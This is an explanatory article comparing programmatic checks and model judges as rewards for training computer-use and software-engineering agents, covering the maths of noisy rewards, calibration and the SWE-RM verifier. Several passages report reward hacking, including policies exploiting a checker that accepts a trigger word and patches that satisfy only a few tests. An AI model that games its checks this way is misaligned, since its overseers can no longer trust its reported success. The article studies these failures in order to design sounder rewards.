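# Training agents with programmatic rewards and with judged rewards: what controlled comparisons show

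## The two kinds of reward and what a controlled comparison is

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Developers now apply this method to agents, which are language models that act over many steps through tools such as a browser, a shell or a screen. An agent might, for example, repair a bug in a code repository or change a setting in a desktop program.

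An agent's reward can come from two main sources. A programmatic reward comes from code that checks the outcome, for example by running tests or reading a configuration file. A judged reward comes from a model, called the judge, that reads the record of the attempt or its result and decides how well it went. The judge is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes in images. The kind of reward may affect how capable an agent becomes or which habits it picks up, and a few recent experiments have trained agents both ways to find out.

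### From instruction to policy update

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop. One task is to delete the cookies that Amazon has left in the browser. The task begins in a virtual machine with a prepared starting state. The agent receives the instruction and an observation, usually a screenshot, and produces an action, such as a click at certain pixel coordinates. The machine carries out the action and returns a new observation. This repeats until the agent declares the task done or impossible, or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the paper's experiments. The full record of actions and observations is called the trajectory, or rollout.

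The reward is computed only at this point. A script copies the cookie data out of the virtual machine and looks for Amazon's entries. The reward is 1 if they are gone and 0 otherwise, though some OSWorld tasks also allow partial credit. The agent therefore gets one number for everything it did. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, puts typical trajectories at 50 to 200 steps.

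Training then adjusts the policy, which is the agent's model regarded as something that assigns probabilities to actions. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without it: the policy attempts the same task several times, and the average reward of those attempts serves as the expectation. *SmartSnap* (2025) states the rule for whole agent trajectories:

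$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where R_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and A_i is the "advantage" of rollout i. This step is group normalization.

Suppose the agent tries the cookie task four times. The first rollout deletes the cookies. The second reaches the confirmation dialog but never confirms, the third clears the browsing history instead, and the fourth acts aimlessly until the step limit. The script returns 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the first rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update makes the actions of the first rollout more probable and those of the other three less probable. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives every step of a rollout the same advantage, so the update reinforces a pointless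 click in the successful rollout as much as the click that deleted the cookies. It also clips the update, so once an action's probability has moved outside a band of 0.8 to 1.28 times its old value in the direction the advantage favors, moving it further does not increase the training objective.

If a judge replaces the script and scores the same four attempts 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the advantages become roughly 1.41, 0.47, −0.78 and −1.09. Training now makes the second attempt's actions more likely, even though that attempt failed. The formula can't show whether this gives the agent useful credit for getting most of the way or teaches it to stop at the dialog.

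When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the numerator and the denominator are both zero. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that implementations either add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group. Either way, the policy learns nothing from that task. With a pass-or-fail check, this happens whenever a task is far too hard or far too easy for the current policy. Graded scores from a judge seldom tie exactly, so the two kinds of reward can differ in how many tasks contribute to training, regardless of which is right more often.

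*Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses direct preference optimization instead of GRPO, pairing a successful attempt with a failed one at the same task and training the model to prefer the successful one.

### Programmatic rewards

For software tasks the check is usually a set of unit tests. In the setup of Da and colleagues, the agent gets the text of a GitHub issue, a snapshot of the repository and a container in which it can run code, and it produces a patch. The test suite includes regression tests, which confirm that existing functions still work, and tests aimed at the issue itself. These tests run the program, so they check its behavior, but only the behavior that somebody thought to test. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests taken from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue, so a correct patch can fail.

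Desktop and web tasks mostly rely on state checks. *OS-Omni* (2026) lists what such a check may inspect on the web: form submissions, shopping carts, orders, bookmarks, downloads, and database records. *OS-MAP* (2025) explains that any sequence of actions counts as long as the system reaches the desired state. State checks therefore accept unusual solutions, but they miss side effects they don't test for. For example, a script that only checks whether any Amazon cookies remain will pass an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser. A check can include conditions to prevent this, including conditions on how the agent does the task. In one group of *OS-Omni* tasks, the agent has to move files between a phone and a desktop, and it fails if it types the name of either of two tools that control the phone from the computer.

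String and URL matches take less effort than state checks but verify less. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes how WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, uses all three. A string match looks for expected content in the agent's answer, and a URL match compares the browser's final address with the expected one. Neither checks what the agent did along the way, and a string match may fail a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. A later revision, WebArena Verified, checks some tasks by looking for a particular network request from the browser. An agent that does the same job through a programming interface never sends that request, so the paper uses an adapted check to grade such agents.

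Who wrote the code does not affect the classification. In *InfiniteWeb* (2026), a language model writes the check, a small JavaScript function that reads the variables a website has stored and returns true or false. The reward is still programmatic because no model decides it during training. *OS-Helix* (2026) has a model review check code, and the model's instructions are essentially a list of false positives, which are failed attempts marked as success: the untouched starting state, an empty or outdated file, or a file in the wrong place. A false negative is a successful attempt marked as failure. False positives can lead to reward hacking, which is behavior that raises the reward without doing what the task asks.

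Rewards for similarity to a reference solution belong in a separate category, although they look like programmatic rewards because code computes them. The code compares the agent's patch with a known correct patch, or its clicks with a recorded demonstration, without running anything or checking the outcome. A patch that copies the reference except for one reversed comparison scores high even though it leaves the program broken, while a different but correct repair scores low. Xie and colleagues made the same complaint about earlier benchmarks built on demonstrations, which assumed one solution per task and penalized the others. An experiment that compares a judge with a similarity score therefore doesn't show how the judge compares with a check of behavior.

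### Judged rewards

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, write the contrast between a script and a screenshot judge as two functions:

$$r_{\text{script}} = F_T(S_{\text{env}}), \qquad r_{\text{vlm}} = G_\theta(T, S_{\text{traj}})$$

The script reads S_env, the state of the environment after the attempt (files, settings and application data). The judge reads the task instruction T and the visible trajectory S_traj. F has the subscript T because each task needs its own function, while a single judge G, with parameters θ, is used for all tasks.

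A judge can't check what its input doesn't show. Shi and colleagues give the example of exporting a presentation to the desktop as an image file. The screenshots may show a correct export dialog, but confirming that the file exists and contains the right slide requires checking the disk. They collected 321 desktop trajectories. The evidence was in a generated file in 192 of them and in a hidden setting or similar state in 89. For the other 40, the screen would typically be enough. They chose the set to emphasize cases where the screen is not enough, so the proportions are weak evidence about desktop work in general.

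The simplest judge is a general model with a prompt. A learned verifier is a judge trained on labeled trajectories to predict success. Shum and colleagues train theirs to read a software agent's whole trajectory, including every command and its output, and answer with a single token, YES or NO, without running anything itself. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. A training trajectory is labeled positive if its patch makes the previously failing tests pass. A verifier trained this way therefore partly predicts what a programmatic reward would have been, and it can inherit the tests' mistakes.

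Other designs divide the work among several model calls. In the judge of Wan and colleagues, one agent describes what changed between each pair of screenshots, and another names the element that each click hit. A third reads the resulting timeline and asks a fourth about a screenshot it selects, for up to eight rounds, before scoring the attempt. The work is divided this way because judges miss decisive details more often when they see many screenshots. Wan and colleagues tested a simpler judge on 123 trajectories, always including the one screenshot that showed whether the attempt had succeeded. When they added other screenshots from the same trajectory, the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 68 to 61.

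Shi and colleagues built a judge that inspects the machine itself. It proposes conditions that should hold if the task is complete, then opens files, runs commands or clicks through menus to check each one, and returns the fraction that hold. It has access to the same evidence as a script, but it still counts as a judge because a model decides what to look for and whether the evidence suffices.

Studies in this literature often use two measures of a judge's quality. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random success above a random failure. Calibration error is the average gap between a judge's confidence scores and the observed success rate. If only 60% of the attempts that a judge scores at 0.9 succeed, the judge is badly calibrated. A judge can have a high AUC and still be badly calibrated.

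Some environments combine programmatic and judged rewards into a hybrid reward. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an environment for tool-calling agents, uses the execution log to check whether each call had the right format and whether the calls came in the required order. Three language models then vote on whether the agent completed the task and whether it based its answer on what the tools returned.

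### What makes a comparison controlled

Developers use judges mainly because programmatic checks take a lot of work to write and maintain. For OSWorld, nine authors annotated the tasks by hand, giving each task its own setup and evaluation script, and the benchmark needed 134 different evaluation functions. Some checks required reverse engineering, for example to decrypt a mail program's account data. Wan and colleagues point out that a check can stop working when the application changes version, and that stored answers go out of date, for example when a company appoints a new chief executive. For an instruction such as "draw a picture", no one can write a check. A judge needs only the instruction and the record, so developers can use it almost anywhere, but it makes errors and takes time to run. Developers want to know how much they give up, if anything, by training on its judgments.

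A controlled comparison trains the same starting model on the same tasks, with the same algorithm and number of steps, and changes only the reward. Wan and colleagues ran such a comparison with two open models and three groups of OSWorld tasks (the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and the operating system). They trained a separate policy for each combination of model, task group and reward. Every run used GRPO with eight rollouts per task and lasted 75 steps. The reward came either from OSWorld's own rules or from one of three judges.

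The grader is whatever scores the agents after training. It is chosen separately from the training reward, even when the same code does both jobs. Wan and colleagues graded all their agents with OSWorld's rules on tasks kept out of training. Only one group of agents had trained on the same kind of check that graded it, which affects how to interpret the result.

Most studies of judges as rewards are not controlled comparisons with programmatic rewards. Of the earlier computer-use systems that Wan and colleagues classify, three (OpenWebRL-Judge, OS-Themis and VAGEN) had been compared only with other judges or the untrained agent. Beating the untrained agent shows that a judge's reward carries some usable signal, but not whether a programmatic reward would have done better with the same training. Two more, StainFlow and ADMIRE, add their scores to an existing rule, which measures what a judge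 contributes on top of a check, not whether it could replace one. PRO-CUA comes closer because it outperforms a rule-based baseline, but that rule matches reference actions, and a GPT-5 judge does the grading.

Wan and colleagues describe their comparison as, to their knowledge, the first between training with a judge and training with a benchmark's native rules. This claim is best read as applying to computer-use agents, since Shum and colleagues had already compared a learned verifier with tests for training software agents in December 2025. Shi and colleagues also reported training on their judge's rewards alongside training on evaluation scripts, in the same month that Wan and colleagues reported their comparison.

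All of these experiments need tasks that already have a working programmatic check, which are the tasks where a judge is least needed. Better design cannot remove this limitation. Applying the results to tasks without a check means assuming that the judge makes similar errors there, about as often.

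## How errors in a reward change what an agent learns

Programmatic and judged rewards both contain errors. The effect of an error on training depends on how often it occurs and whether the agent can learn to cause it.

### Random errors

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, treat a judge as a noisy channel. Every attempt has a true outcome r\*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The judge's verdict r usually matches it but sometimes flips it. The judge rejects a true success with probability e+ (the false-negative rate) and accepts a failure with probability e− (the false-positive rate). A successful attempt therefore earns 1 − e+ on average and a failed one earns e−. The difference is

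$$D = \mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*=1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*=0] = 1 - e_+ - e_-$$

D is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a coin flip, and negative for a judge that accepts failures more often than successes. The same model applies to a programmatic check.

A judge with e− = 0.2 and e+ = 0.1 has D = 0.7. If an agent attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice, this judge rewards on average 1.8 of the two successes and 1.2 of the six failures, so 60% of the rewarded attempts are real successes. If the agent succeeds only once, the judge rewards on average 0.9 successes and 1.4 failures, and the share drops to 39%. Most of the reward now goes to failures, although the judge's error rates are unchanged. Training still moves in the right direction on average, because 39% is well above the 12.5% of all attempts that succeeded.

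*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when such a reward is normalized within a group, the expected advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by D/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The table applies this formula to the example, using the share of successes in the group as the policy's success rate.

| True successes among 8 rollouts | Share of rewarded rollouts that are real | Advantage gap, perfect judge | Advantage gap, noisy judge |
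|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 60% | 2.31 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 39% | 3.02 | 1.55 |

The noisy judge loses 30% of the gap when half the attempts succeed and almost 50% when one in eight succeeds, so the same error rates slow learning most on the hardest tasks.

Rad and colleagues then derive how p, the policy's probability of failing at a task, changes during training:

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{D}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

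Here η is the learning rate. If D is positive, p shrinks toward zero, and noise only affects how long this takes. If D is zero, the policy drifts, and if D is negative, training makes it worse. The derivation leaves out clipping and the penalty many implementations add to keep the policy close to its starting point. To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and flipped some of its rewards at random. Accuracy rose when D was positive and fell when D was negative.

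Noise still lowered scores within the training budget. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, lists the scores at D = 0.3. The model reached 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives. The formula suggests that false positives lowered the score more because, when most attempts fail, they scatter rewards over many rollouts, which raises σ and shrinks the advantage gap.

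Errors also change which groups produce an update. If all eight attempts at a task fail, an accurate check produces no update, but the judge in the example accepts at least one of the failures 83% of the time. If it accepts exactly one, group normalization gives that failure an advantage of 2.65, and the update reinforces it strongly. Random errors favor no particular failure, so these updates cancel out over many groups, but they add noise to training. When all eight attempts at an easy task succeed, the judge rejects at least one of them 57% of the time, and the update then discourages a correct solution.

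False negatives can also remove the training signal from a useful group of attempts. Suppose a strict check never accepts a failure but rejects half of all successes. If only one of the eight attempts in a group succeeds, then half the time the check gives all eight a reward of zero, and the policy learns nothing from the success.

In experiments, randomly flipping rewards has mostly slowed learning, but the amount of flipping that models tolerate varies. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40% of the questions inverted, against 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model in the same experiment collapsed with only 30% inverted, even though D was 0.4. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) covers code generation and scientific questions. According to Gupta and Joshi,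 its models stayed within 2 points of the clean run when it flipped the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups, but lost 3.0 to 4.7 points when it flipped 10% of individual rollouts. A positive D therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn well in a given training run.

### Errors that the agent can reproduce

The noise model assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any failed attempt, but real errors often depend on some feature of the attempt. Suppose a judge accepts every attempt that ends with a "file saved" notice on the screen and judges all other attempts correctly. At first, 2% of the agent's failed attempts end with the notice, so e− is 0.02 and D is 0.98. Attempts that end with the notice always earn a reward, while other attempts earn one only when they succeed, so training makes the notice more common. D falls to 0.1 once 90% of failed attempts end with the notice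 and to zero once all of them do, so the value measured at the start was correct only for the original policy.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, identify the term missing from the simple model as the covariance between the judge's error and the direction an update would move the policy, among attempts with the same true outcome. This covariance is zero when errors are random, but when a feature of the attempt triggers them, it pushes the policy toward that feature.

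An experiment by Egashira and colleagues, summarized by Gupta and Joshi, varied how easily a model could find a feature that earned undeserved reward. The model solved arithmetic tasks, and a modified checker also accepted wrong answers that contained a trigger. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the trigger was the word "python", and stalled at 64.3% when it was the opening word "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such a drop, because using it gained the model too little reward. The size of the drop followed the trigger's advantage multiplied by how often the model used the trigger before training. Policies have exploited real judges' errors in the same way.

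Some systematic errors are harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on programming tasks whose original tests accept some wrong programs. Training on these tests raised the measured reward by 8.37 points compared with training on stricter ones, while accuracy on held-out tasks stayed within the margin set in advance. Nearly half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. Three unrelated models wrote the same characteristic wrong programs before training, so the weak tests rewarded existing mistakes. Gupta and Joshi add that the share of such programs did not grow over 800 training steps.

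Errors in programmatic rewards are rarely random. A faulty test gives the same wrong verdict every time it sees the same patch. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) raises this objection to the experiments with random flips. It also reports that a dataset behind an earlier claim of robustness contained correct answers among its supposedly wrong ones. After the labels were rechecked, models were trained against answer keys made from a model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These results are compatible with those from random flips, which concern mistakes that average out rather than mistakes that push training the same way each time.

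Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The evidence comes mainly from mathematics and other tasks with a single response. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Shum and colleagues and Sumyk and Kosovan have run training experiments on agentic verification, although Gupta and Joshi write that no such studies exist yet. Nobody has repeated the trigger experiment with an agent that uses a browser or a shell. Long trajectories may contain more features that could mislead a judge, but it may also be harder to trace a final reward to any one of them.

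### Correcting a judge's reward

If the error rates are known, a simple formula turns the judge's verdict into an unbiased estimate of the true outcome:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - e_-}{D}$$

With the rates from the example, an accepted attempt earns 1.14 and a rejected one −0.29. A true success earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 on average, and a failure earns 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.

Sumyk and Kosovan used PPO to train UI-TARS, an open computer-use agent, on these corrected rewards. The judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, received only the instruction and the final screenshot. They wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on each of macOS, Windows and Linux, 7,560 in total. They trained on two thirds of these, along with task descriptions from three existing datasets, and used the remaining third to measure the judge's error rates on each operating system against labeled outcomes. They then tested the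 trained agents on one benchmark per operating system.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw reward, one model for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Corrected reward, one model for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Raw reward, one model per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected reward, one model per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

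The corrected reward beat the raw one by 5.1 points on average when each system had its own model, and by 1.6 points when the systems shared one. Much of the improvement over the untrained agent came from the raw reward, which alone added 7.5 points in the per-system models. Sumyk and Kosovan write in their conclusion that raw rewards slightly degraded performance on OSWorld, but their results table shows the success rate rising from 28.3% to 38.5% or 41.8%. No agent in the experiment trained on a programmatic reward, so the results can't show how much the judge's errors lowered performance compared with a programmatic check.

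The correction could not have produced any gain under group normalization. It subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by another, and group normalization removes the effect of both by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose the judge accepts three of eight rollouts. The raw rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, which gives advantages of 1.29 and −0.77. The corrected rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.69, which gives the same advantages. The corrected mean is a better estimate of the success rate, but normalization removes it before the policy update. This holds even if error rates differ between tasks, because all rollouts in a group attempt the same task. The correction would change the advantages only if error rates differed between rollouts in the same group.

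PPO doesn't compare rollouts within a group, so the constants can affect training there. But they can't separate real successes from false ones, because every accepted attempt earns 1.14 whether or not it succeeded. The share of real successes among the rewarded rollouts stays at 60%. Sumyk and Kosovan note that such a transformation makes no difference to policy-gradient methods in expectation, so the gain must come from side effects of the new scale or from chance.

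The correction could plausibly have several side effects. Dividing by D enlarges the differences between rewards, which acts like a higher learning rate unless the implementation rescales the advantages afterwards. The correction also makes the reward for a rejected attempt negative. If PPO's second model, which estimates the expected reward, starts near zero, rejected attempts would count as worse than expected from the first update. Finally, Sumyk and Kosovan discount the reward by the number of steps. This leaves a reward of zero unchanged but shrinks a negative one, so the agent receives a smaller penalty for a long failure than for a short one.

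The results also don't look like the effect of removing noise. Removing noise should help the shared model most, because the judge's error rates differ between systems and the correction can rebalance them. For a model trained on one system, the correction only applies two fixed constants. Yet the gain was three times as large for the separate models. Sumyk and Kosovan report one success rate per configuration and no repeated runs, so part of the gain may be chance. Training on raw rewards with a matched scale and learning rate would have tested the other explanations.

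Cai and colleagues had proved the cancellation for GRPO and designed their corrections to account for it. One of them, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, e+. It gives every accepted answer a weight of e+ and every rejected answer a weight of e+ − 1, and the update uses these weights without group normalization. With e+ = 0.2, an accepted answer has a weight of 0.2 and a rejected one −0.8, so the model learns mainly from rejections.

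Cai and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems with four models. The main reward came from a rule that compares the final answer with an answer key. In some runs, a small language model rechecked answers that the rule had rejected, a step they call an appeal. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Rule | Judge | Rule with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
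|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Unlike Sumyk and Kosovan's experiment, this one includes training with a programmatic reward, but its models answer questions instead of acting through tools. Every model scored higher when trained with the rule than with the judge, by 1.2 to 11.5 points, and the Llama model trained with the judge did worse than before training. Rules suit mathematics well because an answer key covers nearly everything that matters.

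The gain from the forward correction is harder to interpret. Its weights differ from the raw reward only by a constant, which again makes no difference in expectation. Cai and colleagues point out that the constant matters in practice, with small batches, clipping and a penalty for leaving the starting policy. But their corrected runs also drop group normalization, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

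They also tried errors that depended on the format of the answer. The false-positive rate was 0.2, and the false-negative rate was 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others, so D was positive throughout. Even so, the smaller Qwen model's score fell from 20.3 to 17.6 with uncorrected training, while it rose to 31.9 with the forward correction. In later work, Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on answer keys made from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates, and that nobody has tested it against false positives that a policy can exploit.

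### Ranking and calibration

A judge can be good at picking the best of many attempts at the same task and still fail as a training reward. Developers often choose judges by how well they pick, which can mislead them. Shum and colleagues compared two learned verifiers, A and B, that were about equally good at picking. Selection by A raised a software agent's success rate by 4.7%, and selection by B raised it by 4.5%. When the verifiers were used as rewards, training with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

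The two verifiers differed on other measures. A's AUC was higher by 0.095, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. Across 32 attempts at each of eight tasks, A gave successes high scores and failures low ones, while B's scores for successes and failures overlapped. Training uses the scores of all the attempts, but picking the best attempt depends only on the top score for each task, so a verifier can pick well and still rank the other attempts badly.

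Comparing A and B doesn't show which measure matters, because they differed on both. They were also trained on different data, though each had 20,000 trajectories. A's came from several models and sources, with two successes for every failure. B's came from one source and one model, which was not among the agents under study, with four failures for every success. B may have failed mainly because the policy's trajectories were unlike those it was trained on.

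Shum and colleagues argue that training on a calibrated judge's scores would follow the same gradient as training on the true outcomes. A judge is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 succeed. Let r be the judge's score, c the true outcome, and g the direction of change that makes a trajectory more probable. They claim that calibration makes the average of r·g equal the average of c·g.

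A simple judge disproves the claim. Suppose an agent solves a task by one of two methods, each half the time. One always works and the other never does. A judge that scores every attempt at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of those attempts succeed. The true outcomes favor the working method, but the judge's scores favor neither, and the average of r·g is zero. The argument needs a further condition, which appears when the difference between the two averages is written out for a calibrated judge:

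$$\mathbb{E}[r\,g] - \mathbb{E}[c\,g] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(c, g \mid r)\big]$$

The gradient is unbiased only if this term is zero, which calibration doesn't guarantee. The term is zero, for example, if attempts with the same score don't differ in any way related to both success and the agent's choices.

A judge also doesn't need to be calibrated. One that scores every success at 0.9 and every failure at 0.8 is badly calibrated, but after group normalization it gives the same advantages as a perfect check. Miscalibration can even reduce the variance of the gradient. A judge that halves every true probability of success cuts the variance to a quarter, which contradicts Shum and colleagues' further claim that miscalibration always increases it.

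They argue for AUC on the grounds that every failure scored above a success pushes the update the wrong way. This is closer to what group normalization does, but they computed AUC over all tasks together, while training compares only attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent solves one task 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A judge that scores every attempt at the first task 0.9 and every attempt at the second 0.1 is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.90. But the policy learns nothing, because all the scores within each group are identical. Computing AUC within each task would reveal the problem by giving 0.5.

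Any such measure must also be taken on trajectories from the policy being trained. Shum and colleagues checked the calibration of A and B on trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-Max, a different model from the one they trained. Gupta and Joshi cite a study outside reinforcement learning in which a judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They found that accuracy measured before training predicts the outcome only coarsely. In one set of experiments, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, and judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, a far more accurate checker of mathematics answers improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

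## Tests and learned verifiers as rewards for software engineering agents

Many training tasks for software agents come with tests, which can serve directly as a reward and can also label the trajectories used to train a verifier. Shum and colleagues used tests both ways, training one model with rewards from tests alone, from a learned verifier alone, and from a combination of the two.

### How tests turn a patch into a reward

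A training task usually comes from a bug that developers have already fixed, and it includes two lists of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the agent fixes the bug. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the original code, and the fix must not break them.

*Li²SAO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms for agents, describes how a program scores each attempt. The program starts a fresh container, resets the repository to its original commit and applies the agent's patch. It then restores the protected test files, so the agent gains nothing by editing them, and runs both lists of tests. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Training excludes attempts that broke off because the container or the model server failed, instead of counting them as failures.

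*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) collected 16,550 tasks from GitHub, with an average of 2 fail-to-pass tests and 42 pass-to-pass tests per task. In a typical task, only about two tests check whether the agent fixed the issue, so a patch that handles only the cases in those tests can earn the full reward.

Requiring every test to pass causes the opposite error. If each of 44 tests had a 0.5% chance of failing for an unrelated reason, a correct patch would earn nothing about 20% of the time. Shum and colleagues add that automated pipelines built most training tasks and that nobody checked the quality of their tests. The same faults can affect the tests that grade finished agents.

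### How SWE-RM works

Shum and colleagues built a learned verifier called SWE-RM. To collect training data, they had two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt tasks from four public datasets, which produced over 400,000 trajectories. Many of these failed, ended early or contained bad tool calls, and about 100,000 remained for training. The researchers used fail-to-pass tests to label the trajectories. Their description of the labels doesn't mention pass-to-pass tests, so a patch that fixed the issue but broke something else may have counted as a success.

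The verifier is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. It reads the trajectory and the final patch. If it gives YES (the agent resolved the request) a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

Software trajectories are long, so the verifier needs a large context window. It could score only 12.5% of trajectories with a window of 32,000 tokens, 88.3% with 64,000, and all of them with 256,000. The larger window also made the verifier better at picking the best of 32 attempts, which raised the share of resolved tasks from 67.4% to 74.4%. In training, a short window would leave the longest trajectories without a score.

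The amount and mix of training data mattered too. A verifier trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000. Shum and colleagues also varied the ratio of successes to failures while keeping the total fixed. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, changing the ratio from 2:1 to 1:8 raised the calibration error from 0.080 to 0.349 and lowered the AUC from 0.805 to 0.778.

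The ratio therefore changed calibration far more than ranking, probably because a verifier trained mostly on failures learns to give low scores, while Qwen3-Coder-Flash resolves about half of its tasks. The verifier's scores would then be too low for nearly every attempt. Group normalization removes any shift shared by all rollouts in a group, so some of this calibration error would not affect training.

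The finished verifier had an AUC of 0.783 on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 0.768 on attempts by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success more than a fifth of the time. Its calibration error was about 0.05 for both models.

Shum and colleagues believe that a large and varied dataset lets the verifier learn what a correct patch looks like even though some labels are wrong. They also removed every task that no attempt had solved, because overly strict tests often cause this. The filter removes tasks whose tests reject every patch, along with some that are merely hard, but it can't detect tests that accept wrong patches. If weak tests accept the same kind of wrong patch across many tasks, training on more data would teach the verifier to accept it too.

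### Training on tests, on the verifier and on both

The policy also started from Qwen3-30B-A3B and had supervised training on agent trajectories collected in-house before reinforcement learning. It used OpenHands, an open platform that gives a model tools for editing and running code. The training tasks came from the SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench datasets, and Shum and colleagues removed tasks that were too easy or too hard. Each update used 64 problems with 16 rollouts each, and a rollout could last up to 100 steps.

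Shum and colleagues trained with GSPO, which normalizes rewards within a group as GRPO does, but clips the average change in probability over the whole trajectory instead of each token's change. They chose it because it is more stable for models that use only part of their parameters for each token.

They trained the policy with four different rewards. One came only from tests, one only from SWE-RM, and one only from a poorly calibrated verifier. The fourth was a hybrid that adds SWE-RM's score s to a value that depends on the outcome:

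$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the patch resolves the issue} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the attempt is unfinished} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since s lies between 0 and 1, a resolved attempt earns between 1 and 2, and a finished attempt that fails earns between 0 and 1. The verifier can't raise a failure's reward above a success's, but it can still cause training to reinforce a failure. The table shows an invented group of four finished attempts.

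| Attempt | Tests | Verifier score | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.4 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| 2 | Fail | 0.9 | −0.58 | 0.47 |
| 3 | Fail | 0.2 | −0.58 | −0.85 |
| 4 | Fail | 0.1 | −0.58 | −1.03 |

The hybrid reward makes the second attempt's actions more likely, even though that attempt's patch failed. The verifier has even more influence when every attempt fails. Suppose four failures get scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. Group normalization gives the last one an advantage of 1.73, the same as a lone success gets under the tests-only reward, so a score difference of 0.1 moves the policy as strongly as a real success would.

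On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 human-checked GitHub issues, the hybrid-trained agent resolved 54.8% and the tests-only agent 51.8%. Some of this 15-issue difference could be chance. The hybrid reward's penalty for unfinished attempts may also have contributed, because Shum and colleagues describe the tests-only reward as a plain 0 or 1.

The tests-only run improved slowly at first and leveled off early. The verifier-only run improved faster at the start but later converged at a lower level. The hybrid run improved fastest and most smoothly, and it ended highest.

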